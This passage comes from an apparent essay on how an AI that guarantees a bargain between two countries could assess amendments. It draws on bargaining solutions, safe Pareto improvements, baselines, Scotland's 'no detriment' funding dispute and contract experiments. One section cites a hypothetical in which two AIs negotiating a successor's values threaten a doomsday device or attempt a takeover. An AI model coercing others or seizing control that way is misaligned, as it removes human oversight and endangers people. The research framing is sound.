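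A guarantor AI could similarly recognize strength that came from ordinary growth and ignore strength that North had built up for the sake of renegotiation. The two would be hard to separate, because a growing economy can support a larger army even if no one plans to use it against the bargain. And once North has its forces, if the AI refuses to change the terms, North leaves and South is worse off than if the AI had conceded. The policy deters North only if North believes beforehand that the AI will refuse even when South begs it to concede.

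A weakening country may also attack before its position gets worse. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model in which war wastes resources, so some peaceful split is always better for both sides than fighting. They may still fight if one side is growing stronger, because that side can't credibly promise to honor today's split later. The paper is about a possible conflict between AI systems and humanity, but the model comes from research on wars between states.

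Suppose North and South are still equally strong, and fighting now would leave each with 40 units a year for good. South knows that North will be much stronger next year, and that the AI will then move the terms to (70, 30). If South's discount factor is 0.9, keeping the peace is worth an average of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 units a year, less than the 40 from fighting. So the AI's readiness to concede gives South a reason to start the war that the concession was supposed to prevent. Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, which rational parties may be able to bargain through, according to an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that Goldstein cites.

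A concession can cause the next demand. Goldstein's example is territory, like the Golan Heights, that gives its holder a military advantage. If North spent its extra 20 units on more forces, its outside option might rise again, and the smallest concession needed next year would be larger. An AI that had to concede something would do better to hand over things that don't add to North's power, if North would accept them.

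### Deals that expire

The parties could agree to renegotiate on a fixed date instead of adjusting the terms whenever power shifts. Forethought sees some merit in an early agreement that covers only the resources the parties expect to be useful in the next 20 years or so, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if their values changed or if they had relied on AI advice they didn't fully understand. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks they might not have signed without this provision.

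But if one side is more powerful when the deal comes up for renewal, the new terms will favor that side, and the deal loses much of its value as insurance against falling behind. Forethought also warns that both sides may race for the strongest position as renewal approaches, which could unravel the original deal before it expires.

A long term can make this race more tempting. Suppose the AI resets North's share to match North's outside option only once every 20 years. North would have to maintain its extra forces only in the renewal year. It would spend 15 units once and receive 20 more units a year for 20 years, a gain of 385 before discounting. Frequent renewals would make each race less rewarding, but there would be more races, and each deal would insure the parties for a shorter time.

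### Whether North can leave

The argument for conceding depends on whether North can really leave the bargain or override the AI. If it can't, its outside option of 70 isn't real, and raising its share would take 20 units from South without protecting South from anything.

Thomas and Worrall's later model covers intermediate cases. In it, a party stays if the contract is worth at least its outside option minus the cost of leaving. Suppose the AI controls enough of North's infrastructure to make leaving cost North 20 units a year. North would then get 50 by leaving, the same as it gets by staying, so the original terms hold. If leaving cost only 5 units, North would have to get 65 to stay. Up to 20 units, each unit the AI can add to North's cost of leaving is a unit that South keeps.

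Another way for North to escape the terms is to override the AI. If North could secretly rewrite the AI's instructions, it wouldn't need to break the bargain, and the AI's rule on amendments would protect South only as far as tampering was difficult or risky. North's real outside option is the better of breaking the bargain and overriding the AI, after accounting for the drawbacks of each.

The AI may have to guess whether North would leave if refused. Let q be the chance that it would. Refusing gives South an average of 50 − 40q units, and conceding gives it 30 for certain. If South cares only about the average, refusing is better for it whenever q is below one-half. A cautious South would want the AI to concede at a lower q. But if North knew the threshold, it would try to look more willing to leave than it was, so the AI has a reason to set the threshold higher than it would if it considered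 only a single case.

The principals can influence q before anyone makes a threat. Forethought suggests that rival powers could agree to grow in proportion to each other, so that neither can ever take everything. The treaty that limited defenses against nuclear missiles worked similarly by keeping both sides vulnerable, which made an attack less attractive. Forethought also suggests merging functions, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. If North's factories depended on parts made in South, a collapse of the bargain would be worth less than 70 to North.

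The two sides can grow in step only if each can see what the other is building. Forethought worries that the technologies one side would need to break away might be easy to amass in secret. In that case, the AI might not find out that North could break away until North was ready to do so.

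## The case for asking more than that no one loses

If the AI is strong enough that North can't leave or override it, South's 50 units are safe, but the no-loss rule gives South no claim to more. When the better method raises the total to 120, the AI would accept (70, 50), (60, 60) or (50, 70). So if it relies on its own calculations, the whole gain goes to whichever country proposes first. A veto would give South some leverage, since South would lose nothing by refusing North's offer, while North would miss out on 20 units. But North may have other ways to press South, such as cutting off trade that the bargain doesn't cover.

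The effect builds up over time. If the countries find five such improvements and North takes all the gains, the division becomes (150, 50). South has never lost a unit, yet its share has fallen from half to a quarter. North can also spend its extra 100 units on forces, and the AI may then be too weak to protect South's 50.

Critics of the no-loss rule can accept it as a minimum and still want a second condition on how the parties divide the surplus. The English Court of Appeal required such a condition in 2025 when it rejected a rescue plan for the Petrofac group. The hard part is saying which division the AI should require.

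### When growth makes someone poorer

The Nash solution is an obvious candidate. North and South can pass units to each other without waste, so it splits any gain between them evenly. But when parties can't transfer units one for one, an improvement in their options can leave one of them worse off under the Nash solution.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes an alternative to Nash's solution. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a summary of that paper, gives an example that shows why. Two parties get nothing if they disagree. They can agree on (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or on a lottery among these. Nash's solution is (75, 75), where the product of the gains is 5,625. If (100, 70) also becomes possible, then for any payoff to the first party, the second can get at least as much as before, and usually more. When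 the first party gets 75, for example, the second can now get 77.5. Yet Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), where the product is 7,000, and the second party's payoff falls from 75 to 70.

Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' payoffs, so it weighs percentage changes. Going from (75, 77.5) to (100, 70) raises the first party's payoff by a third and lowers the second party's by about a tenth, so the solution favors the move.

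Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition, about choosing from a smaller set, with one called monotonicity. If one party's best possible payoff stays the same, and the other can now get at least as much as before alongside any payoff the first might receive, then the other should not end up with less. Together with Nash's first three conditions, this leaves exactly one solution for two parties. The parties first find the most that each could get if the other got only its disagreement payoff. They then move from the disagreement point toward this pair of maximums, which they usually can't reach, and stop at the frontier. Each ends up with the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example both maximums are 100, so the solution moves from (75, 75) to about (76.9, 76.9), and both parties benefit.

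The protection lapses when the other party's maximum rises. Suppose two parties can get 100 each, and then a new option appears that would give the first party 200 and the second nothing. The maximums are now 200 and 100, so the solution gives the first party twice as much as the second. With lotteries between the old option and the new one, they get about 133.3 and 66.7. The second party loses a third of its payoff because of an option that only the first party would want.

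A simpler rule avoids both losses by giving the parties equal gains over the disagreement point. The table compares the three solutions, with disagreement at (0, 0) throughout.

| Best agreements available | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) | (75, 75) | (75, 75) | (75, 75) |
| The same, plus (100, 70) | (100, 70) | (76.9, 76.9) | (76.9, 76.9) |
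| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | (100, 100) | (100, 100) |
| The same, plus (200, 0) | (100, 100) | (133.3, 66.7) | (100, 100) |

An AI that recalculated everyone's share with Nash's formula, or with Kalai and Smorodinsky's, would sometimes break the no-loss rule when the total grew.

### Bargaining from the last agreement

Equal gains is the best-known of the solutions Kalai described in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), each of which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as one to one or two to one. If the options improve, the parties' gains grow in the same ratio, so nobody gets less.

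These solutions also let the parties bargain in steps. They can settle on something now, treat that agreement as the new disagreement point when better options turn up, and reach the same result as if they had waited and settled everything at once.

Nash's solution lacks this property. In the first example, parties who wait for the better options agree on (100, 70). If they first settle on (75, 75) and then bargain over the improvement from there, they reach about (79.2, 76.3). The first party would therefore want to delay signing or reopen the deal later, and the second would want to sign early and keep what it had. With equal gains, the parties reach (76.9, 76.9) either way, so neither has a reason to fight over the timing.

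If North and South bargain in steps, they start from the settled division of (50, 50). The better method adds 20 units, and equal gains brings them to (60, 60). If a later discovery adds 12 more, they move to (66, 66). If they instead start from the breakdown outcome of (70, 10), agreeing on the new total of 120 creates a surplus of 40, and equal gains gives (90, 30), which leaves South 20 units worse off than at (50, 50). The equal-gains rule doesn't determine which starting point to use, but only (50, 50) builds on what the countries have already settled.

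Splitting gains equally requires comparing one party's gain with another's. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's don't require this, because rescaling either party's utility doesn't change the outcome they select. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) objects that splitting gains equally makes sense only when the parties share a common currency with equal utility for both. North and South can compare their gains by counting units. But if an amendment improved North's security and South's harvest, the AI would need an exchange rate between the two. The countries would do better to agree on that rate at the start than to argue about it once they know which of them it favors.

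### Gains that the parties can't share evenly

With three or more principals, insisting on equality can deny one person a gain without helping the others. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give an example in which three people get nothing if they disagree. If they agree, they can give 1 to any one person, 1 each to the first and second, or 1 each to the first and third. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each person an expected one-half, and so does equal gains. But a coin toss between the last two options would give the first person 1 for certain and the other two the same expected one-half. Goel and Krishnaswamy note that for three or more parties, no solution can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic at once.

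The lexicographic maxmin solution raises the lowest payoff as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It would pick the coin toss. A guarantor AI could follow the same order, insisting on an even split where possible and then accepting any further gain that harms nobody. It would turn down (70, 50) when North could have shared the 20 units. If North's gain was prestige, which North couldn't pass on, and North had nothing else to offer, the AI would accept the amendment, because refusing would deprive North of the gain and help no one.

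North may also object that it paid for the improvement. Suppose it spends 12 units a year on research to keep the better method running. If the AI splits the 20 units evenly, North gets 10 and is 2 units worse off than if it had done no research. This is hold-up again, since South collects half the benefit of spending that North can't take back. The AI should deduct the 12 units first and split the remaining 8 evenly. North would then get 66 units, or 54 after paying for the research, and South would get 54.

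*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* adds that a fair compromise should not let a party contribute very little and gain a lot. If one does, the others may be better off splitting away and cooperating among themselves. North could split away like this if it can use the new method in its own factories without the shared AI. It would then have 70 units whether South agrees or not, so the disagreement point would be (70, 50), no surplus would remain to divide, and none of these solutions would give South a share of the gain.

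Requiring an exact split would invite long arguments about costs and exchange rates. A looser rule could guarantee each country a minimum share of the surplus. If the minimum were a quarter, the AI would accept anything between (65, 55) and (55, 65) and leave the rest to negotiation. South would grow along with North, and small errors in the AI's figures would matter less.

### Improvements that leave the shares in dispute

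The parties may not agree on any of these rules. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, models how advanced AIs might negotiate, and doesn't assume that they will converge on a cooperative bargaining solution. They might, for example, bargain over the specification of a successor AI that they train together, which is similar to the bargain that North and South made. If North insists on counting gains from the breakdown outcome and South on counting them from the original terms, the better method could go unused for years.

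Safe Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off however they would otherwise have bargained, let people gain something without settling such a dispute. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced them in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their setting, people send representatives to play a game for them. They achieve such an improvement by agreeing beforehand to change the goals they give those representatives.

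Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, show how this could work without representatives. Melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries, and both claim the middle of it. Each can send its navy or only announce its claim. Each hopes to send its navy while the other backs down, which is worth 5 to the country that sends it. No agreement can promise 5 to both, because their payoffs can total at most 7.

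The countries can instead agree to each write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, reveal the papers together, and then carry out the lottery they fixed in advance for that combination. The lotteries include outcomes that the countries could reach only by coordinating. In one of these, both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, for payoffs of 8 and −1. Neither would normally claim the whole seaway, because doing so alone would cause an international outcry.

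| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −5.5 and −5.5 |

Each country ranks the outcomes in the same order as before, so the countries face the same kind of dilemma on paper as they would at sea. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will make the same choices. Whatever those choices are, neither country does worse than before. The agreement doesn't specify who should control the seaway, so each country can sign it while still expecting to win. They do need to trust that both will carry out the lottery, but a guarantor AI could run it for them.

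A second method leaves the original bargaining alone and adds a fallback. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to give way, both insist on their favorite slot and nobody meets. But each assistant could run a program that makes the same demand and also proposes the third slot as a fallback. If the demands clash and both programs propose the same fallback, they take it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party expects to do at least as well with some program of this kind as without one, provided it is sure the other side won't treat it more harshly for using one.

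The parties still have to choose the same fallback, which can turn into another dispute over shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it using the lowest payoff that each party could get in any efficient outcome, which they call the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example this is 1 for each. They show that, if both parties make certain assumptions about each other, each should be willing to fall back at least that far. The other side then gets no more from a clash than it would have got by giving in completely, so it has no new reason to be stubborn.

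Applied to the better method, this guarantee is the no-loss rule. Suppose North and South each demand all 20 new units, and the quarrel would halt production long enough to leave both with 40. The available efficient outcomes run from (70, 50) to (50, 70), so the lowest payoff for either country is 50. A fallback can therefore keep the quarrel from leaving either country with less than it already has, but it doesn't guarantee either of them any of the surplus. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their bound can't be raised in general, because parties can have beliefs that keep them from doing any better.

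### What a cushion does to demands

Making conflict less harmful may encourage people to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the method with two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under the method, they make the same demands, but if those clash, each falls back on attempting a takeover without the device. If the second AI had known about this fallback beforehand, it might have demanded 90 percent.

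The Center expects parties to accept a fallback only if it doesn't inflate the other side's demands, and it considers two versions of that condition. The first requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part. The second, which is stricter, requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known of the refusal before choosing them. A party that asks for 60 percent whatever its counterpart does meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50 had it known there would be no fallback.

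A guarantor AI would find the stricter condition hard to meet. If its policy is to limit the damage from every dispute over new gains, the countries will know this when they choose their demands. It could reduce the problem by limiting only the damage to what each country already has, so that both still lose the surplus if they deadlock.

These methods also depend on assumptions that the Center is still examining. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the parties commit independently and can read each other's programs exactly. The Center adds that their published procedure offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, though making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix. An AI that already held both countries' negotiating instructions could satisfy some of these assumptions by checking the instructions directly.

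A more serious problem for a guarantor AI is that safe Pareto improvements deliberately preserve bargaining power. Another of the Center's examples is a simulated conflict, in which the parties negotiate as they otherwise would but honor the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Suppose North threatens to break the bargain and the AI responds with a simulated conflict. The simulation gives North 70 units and South 10, and if the countries evenly divide the 20 units that a real war would have destroyed, the result is (80, 20). A rule designed to be neutral between rivals has then given North the redistributive amendment. An AI that means to uphold the terms can use these methods to settle quarrels over new gains, but it can't treat a threat against the existing shares as the starting point.

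Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When the players could pay each other, agreements like the one about the seaway were possible more often and brought them larger gains. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which safe improvement to adopt, since a payment can move a gain from one player to the other.

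The later paper also describes a scheme that avoids the argument by selling the gain to an outsider. Two rivals have 6 units in total unless both dare the other to back down, in which case they lose 18 in total. They promise never to fight. If both would have dared, they pay the outsider the 24 units they saved, so each ends up as badly off as if they had fought. The outsider pays them in advance for the promise of those 24 units. If it expects each rival to dare one time in six, that promise is worth two-thirds of a unit. The rivals split the price, so each gains a third of a unit and has as much reason to back down as before.

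### When the first bargain was unfair

Dividing the surplus fairly doesn't help much if the original shares were unjust. Suppose North had conquered most of South's territory before they signed, and the original terms were (90, 10). The no-loss rule would protect those terms too, and splitting the gains from the better method equally would give (100, 20), which leaves the gap at 80.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a bargain like this gives the weaker side no reason to keep it. He imagines masters who find it burdensome to control their slaves by force, so they offer to remove the chains if the slaves agree to go on serving. Both sides would gain compared with continued coercion. But once the chains are off, the former slaves have no reason to serve, because only the coercion made the deal look attractive. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to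 comply with a bargain only if nobody entered it with advantages gained by making the others worse off. He divided the gains from an acceptable starting point by a rule that, for two parties, gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

In Gauthier's example, the masters' bargain fails because the former slaves can stop serving. If a guarantor AI enforced the bargain, they would have to continue. The practical warning that unfair deals don't last would then be much weaker, but the moral objection would be stronger, because the AI would be preserving an arrangement that might otherwise have collapsed.

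John Rawls gave a different reason for rejecting unequal starting points. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he denied that giving people whatever their threats can win them is a conception of justice. He asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know what place they would have in society, and thought they would allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. This principle favors (60, 60) over (70, 50) and would also rule out a (90, 10) that did nothing for South. But Rawls was writing about the institutions of a single society, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he declined to apply the principle between countries, so it fits a household or a company more easily than a treaty.

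In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan accepts that when some people are much stronger than others, the peace they agree on might amount to a contract of slavery, which both sides could still prefer to fighting. But he argues for starting from existing rights on the grounds that nobody has the authority to impose different ones, and that argument doesn't depend on the existing rights being just.

This reply is strong when applied to a guarantor AI. An AI that may set aside unfair terms needs a standard of fairness that the principals never agreed on, and it becomes their ruler instead of their guarantor. The power could also help the strong. North, having grown, could claim that the equal split was unfair from the beginning because it ignored how much more North would contribute. South is protected from that claim because the AI doesn't consider such arguments.

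But the reply applies only to what each party already holds, and neither country holds the gains from improvements not yet found. An unjust starting point can therefore come to matter less without any transfer. Suppose the terms are (90, 10) and the countries find four improvements worth 20 units each. All the divisions in the table pass the no-loss test.

| How the AI divides each new gain | Result after four gains |
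|---|---|
| All to North | (170, 10) |
| In proportion to the original shares | (162, 18) |
| Equally | (130, 50) |
| All to South | (90, 90) |

The last division would remove the inequality but leave North with no reason to look for improvements or agree to them. If South got three-quarters of each gain, the result would be (110, 70), and North would still benefit from each improvement.

The original terms could specify which of these the AI should apply, and a principal who signed under pressure might find it easier to win a clause about future gains than a larger share of what the other side already has. If the terms don't specify one, the AI has more reason to require equal gains, after costs, than to favor either country, since nothing in the agreement entitles either to a larger share.

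## No worse off than what? Baselines and reference points

Whether an amendment passes the no-loss test depends on the baseline. So far the AI has measured losses against the original terms, which gave North and South 50 units each. Once conditions change, "what the original terms give" can mean two things, and North would prefer a third baseline.

The signing baseline is what the principals expected from the terms when they agreed to them. The continuation baseline is what the terms would yield now if the AI left them unchanged. The breakdown baseline is what each principal would get if the bargain collapsed. While the yearly total stays at 100, the signing and continuation baselines are both (50, 50), and the breakdown baseline is (70, 10). The table applies all three baselines to the three proposals that North's AI received, assuming that the better method works only while the shared AI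 is running.

| Proposal (North, South) | Signing or continuation baseline (50, 50) | Breakdown baseline (70, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 60) | Passes | Fails, because North gets less than 70 |
| (80, 20) | Fails, because South gets less than 50 | Passes |
| (80, 40) | Fails, because South gets less than 50 | Passes |

The breakdown baseline reverses every verdict, allowing both amendments that take something from South and blocking the only one that gives both countries more than they have. The AI could patch the rule by ignoring shortfalls that already exist, so that (60, 60) would pass. But the rule would still protect only 10 units for South, so North could take 40 of South's 50 in a single amendment.

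The breakdown baseline makes sense when nobody can keep the old terms. English courts compare a rescue plan for a failing company with what would probably happen without it, because the company can't pay what it owes. A guarantor AI should likewise use this baseline only once it has established that it can't uphold the terms. Otherwise a principal could lower the others' baseline by threatening to leave, or by deliberately making their position worse before proposing an amendment.

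### When the total changes by itself

The signing and continuation baselines differ when conditions change unexpectedly. Suppose the terms give each country half of whatever the AI produces. In one case, a drought cuts the total from 100 to 80, and someone then proposes an irrigation scheme that would raise it to 90. In the other, good harvests raise the total from 100 to 120, and North asks for all of the extra 20 units.

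| What has happened | Terms left alone | Proposal | Signing baseline (50, 50) | Continuation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought cuts the total to 80 | (40, 40) | (45, 45) | Refuse, because both get less than 50 | Accept, because both gain 5 |
| Good harvests raise the total to 120 | (60, 60) | (70, 50) | Accept, because neither gets less than 50 | Refuse, because South loses 10 |

The signing baseline gives bad results in both cases. After the drought, it blocks a repair that would help both countries, since no division of 90 units gives each of them 50. After the good harvests, it lets North take 10 units a year that South would have received without an amendment. An AI that used this baseline would also become less protective as the total grew. If the total reached 1,000 units, North could take 950.

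The continuation baseline avoids both errors, but what it protects depends on how the drafters wrote the terms. Under "half each", the countries share the drought's losses and end up at (40, 40). If the terms instead guaranteed South 50 units and gave North the rest, the drought would leave (30, 50) and the good harvests (70, 50), so all the variation in the harvest would fall on North. Neither clause is unfair in itself, and North may have wanted the second because it expected good harvests. But North can't sign it, benefit in the good years, and then ask the AI to use an equal split as the baseline when the drought comes.

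If the terms just say "50 units each," they don't cover a total of 80. North can claim (50, 30), South can claim (30, 50), and both can quote the text. Frydlinger and Hart (2019), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, study similar disputes between businesses. In their example, a customer hires a band for a concert and the trumpeter breaks a finger. The band's manager can hire a cheap, bad replacement or a better one who is worth the extra cost. According to standard theory, the customer pays a bit extra for the better player. Frydlinger and Hart doubt that this would go smoothly. The customer is already getting less than the contract would normally provide, may think a decent manager would supply the better player anyway, and may see the request for money as extortion. If the customer refuses on principle, the concert goes ahead with the bad trumpeter.

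They recommend that the parties write guiding principles such as loyalty and equity into the contract and keep discussing them, so that their ideas of fairness are closer together when something goes wrong. This takes effort, and in their model it's worthwhile only if bad surprises are fairly likely. North and South could do something simpler, such as agreeing beforehand to divide any shortfall in proportion to their shares. The AI needs some such default, because without one, every way of handling the drought leaves one party with less than it thinks the text promised.

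### After an amendment takes effect

Suppose that the AI has accepted (60, 60), and North now proposes (70, 50). If the AI still measures proposals against the original terms, this one passes, since South keeps the 50 it had under them. South could then lose anything it had gained since signing, and would have little reason to reorganize its economy around the new method. So the baseline should be what the terms in force, including accepted amendments, would yield if the AI left them alone.

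That rule can go wrong if the gain later disappears. Suppose the AI accepted (70, 50), which gave North all 20 units gained from the better method, and a few years later a mineral runs out and the method stops working. The total drops back to 100. If the drafters wrote the amendment as percentages of the total, North now gets 58.3 units and South 41.7. South loses 8.3 units a year because of an amendment that passed the no-loss test.

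The amendment can prevent this by dividing only the extra 20 units and keeping the first 100 under the original clause. The countries then go back to (50, 50) when the method fails, and North loses the gain it received. If they had split the gain evenly, each would lose 10.

The question is harder when the countries can't go back to where they were. Suppose South closed its old factories to adopt the method, and having to reopen them after a failure reduces the total by 15 units a year, to 85. Equal shares are then 42.5 each. If both countries had put the chance of failure at 10 percent, South could have expected an average of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 42.5 = 58.25 units from the amendment, compared with 50 without it. Accepting was a good bet, but after a failure South is worse off than if it had refused.

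"No worse off" can therefore mean no worse off on average or no worse off in any outcome. The stricter reading would block this amendment, because 85 units cannot be divided to give both countries 50, and it would block most large projects for the same reason. A compromise is to accept the amendment but have its proposer guarantee the others their old payoff. If North had proposed the switch, it would get 35 units after a failure and South would get 50. North would still expect an average of 57.5, and it would have a reason not to propose methods it privately doubted.

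The AI may also discover that its estimate was wrong. Suppose it approved (70, 50), but South's real payoff is 45. If the amendment became the baseline at once, the no-loss rule would forbid the AI to reverse it, because North would lose 20. The AI could instead treat each amendment as provisional for a few years, compare the results with its forecast, and restore the old terms if someone had lost. A longer trial makes mistakes easier to correct, but anyone who has to build factories for the new method must wait longer to know whether the terms will last.

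### "No detriment" in Scotland

All of this assumes that the AI knows what the old terms would have yielded. Once an amendment has changed how production works, nobody can observe that outcome. The governments of the United Kingdom and Scotland have argued for years about this problem, with billions of pounds at stake.

Scotland voted against independence in September 2014. Two months later the Smith Commission (2014), in which five political parties took part, agreed to give the Scottish Parliament more control over taxes and benefits. The Scottish Government would keep the income tax on Scots' earnings. In return, the UK government would reduce the block grant, the yearly payment that had funded most of Scotland's public services.

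*Analysing the options for Scotland's block grant adjustments* (Bell, Eiser and Phillips, 2023) sets out the principles the parties agreed for this swap. Under "no detriment," neither government's budget should suffer simply because the power had moved. Under another principle, now usually called "taxpayer fairness," when the rest of the UK changes a tax that Scotland runs for itself, only public spending in the rest of the UK should be affected. The parties also agreed that the Scottish budget should bear the full effect of Scotland's own policies, and that the UK government should keep handling shocks that hit the whole country.

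In the first year, "no detriment" is easy to satisfy. If Scotland gains £12 billion of income tax, the UK government cuts the grant by £12 billion, and neither government gains or loses. It gets harder in the second year, because the deduction has to change. If it always equaled what Scotland raised, the Scottish Government could cut taxes at no cost, since the deduction would shrink by the same amount. Bell and colleagues conclude that the deduction has to follow revenue from the equivalent taxes in the rest of the UK, but this leaves open how to adjust it to that revenue.

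The rest of the grant grows by the Barnett formula, which gives Scotland a population-based share of any increase in comparable spending in England. If England's health budget rises by £1,000 million, Scotland gets about £97 million, because its population is 9.7 percent of England's. One option was to increase the deduction in the same way, by as many pounds per person as revenue rose in the rest of the UK. Another was to increase it by the same percentage as revenue per person there.

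The difference matters because Scotland raises less tax per person. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that it raises £80 per person and the rest of the UK raises £100, so that the deduction starts at £80. Then revenue in the rest of the UK rises to £110, for one of two reasons:

| Why revenue elsewhere rose by £10 per person | What Scotland raises | Deduction that satisfies the principle | Principle at stake |
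|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes grew 10 percent everywhere | £88 | £88, a rise of £8 | No detriment |
| The rest of the UK raised its tax rates and spent the money on services that Scotland runs for itself | £80 | £90, a rise of £10 | Taxpayer fairness |

In the growth case, a £10 rise in the deduction would cost Scotland £2 per person, even though its tax base had grown as fast as everyone else's. When the rest of the UK raises its rates, the Barnett formula adds £10 per person to Scotland's grant, and only an equal rise in the deduction stops Scots from benefiting from a tax they don't pay. A formula based only on revenue in the rest of the UK can't produce a smaller rise in the first case and a £10 rise in the second.

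That simplifies the conflict that Bell and colleagues identify. They find that no method fully satisfies all the principles, and that the main conflict is between "taxpayer fairness" and "no detriment". Population growth adds to the dispute, because slower population growth in Scotland reduces its total revenue even if revenue per person keeps pace. A formula based on revenue per person protects the Scottish budget from this. The Nuffield Foundation's *Adjusting Scotland's block grant* presents an Institute for Fiscal Studies analysis, written during the negotiations, which found that both governments claimed to follow the agreed principles but ranked them differently.

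The Herald reported estimates by Bell and his coauthors that the UK government's initial plan would have made Scotland £900 million a year worse off by 2020/21, and £2.8 billion a year by the early 2030s. A compromise the UK government later offered would have cost Scotland £330 million a year by 2020/21. The governments settled on the per-person method and kept it after a 2023 review. Phillips, of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence submitted by David Phillips* that this put "no detriment" ahead of "taxpayer fairness," as the Scottish Government had wanted.

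The parties had also agreed on a rule for the effects of later decisions, which the chair of a UK Parliament committee read out to the Chancellor, George Osborne. If one government's policy imposes costs on the other, the first reimburses the second, and if the policy saves the other money, the first receives a transfer. This rule also needs a baseline, because someone has to estimate what the other government would have spent without the policy.

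A guarantor AI would face the same problem with the better method. Once every factory has switched, the 100 units that the old method would have produced can only be estimated, and North and South will each prefer a different estimate. Scotland's arrangements suggest writing the index into the amendment before either country knows which version favors it, and choosing one that neither can influence. If South's guaranteed payoff rose and fell with South's own output, South would have no reason to try to raise that output. The AI could, for example, leave a few factories on the old method for comparison, or follow production in countries outside the bargain. In Scotland, five parties agreed that nobody should lose, but their agreement didn't settle what the two governments should subtract, so the principals would also have to say which aim comes first when two of them conflict.

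### Old terms as entitlements

The argument for using the terms in force as the baseline has been that they protect insurance, investment and willingness to consider changes. Researchers have separately studied which baseline people themselves use when someone wants to change a deal.

The economists Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, start from the fact that courts can enforce only part of what people want from each other. A judge can establish whether a wedding caterer delivered food, but not whether the cake was as good as it could have been or whether the host was civil to the staff. Hart and Moore assume that people provide these extras willingly if they feel they got what they were entitled to, but "shade," or hold some of them back, if they feel shortchanged. They also assume that the contract determines what each side feels entitled to, which is the best outcome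 the contract allows and no more.

Suppose a contract lets the price of a job fall anywhere between 40 and 60. At a price of 45, the seller feels 15 short of the best case and the buyer feels 5 short. In the model, each side shades until the other has lost a fixed fraction θ of the shortfall. If θ is one-half, the buyer loses 7.5 and the seller 2.5. The two shortfalls add up to 20 at any price in the range, so the pair always loses 10. A contract that fixes the price at 50 avoids this loss but is less flexible, so the job doesn't happen if it turns out to cost the seller 55.

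Hart and Moore call their behavioral assumptions strong and say that no single experiment supports precisely what they assume. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) then ran an experiment with 328 students in Zurich, reported in a paper also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*. The product was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Normal quality had an 80% chance of costing the seller 20 and a 20% chance of costing 80. Low quality cost 5 more, so sellers who cared only about money would never supply it. The buyer chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible contract with a range of prices up to 140. Sellers then competed in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range.

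| When the seller's cost was low | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Share of sellers supplying normal quality | 94 percent | 75 percent |
| Buyer's average profit | 96.8 | 78.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more than those with rigid ones, but took revenge more often, even though it reduced their own earnings. Rigid contracts made trade impossible when costs were high, but buyers who used them earned more overall, 77.9 against 68.9. In another version, the experimenters lowered the top of the flexible contract's price range from 140 to 95, the least that a buyer could offer when costs were high. Sellers with high costs then received slightly less than before, but the share supplying normal quality rose from 70 to 95 percent, apparently because they no longer hoped for a price that the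 contract ruled out.

The contract mattered less when nobody had competed for it. If a random draw set the same prices instead of an auction, the share of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent. A later group, Erlei and Reinhold, repeated the main experiment and found more shading under both contracts but the same trade-off, according to Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*

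### When one side can rewrite the deal

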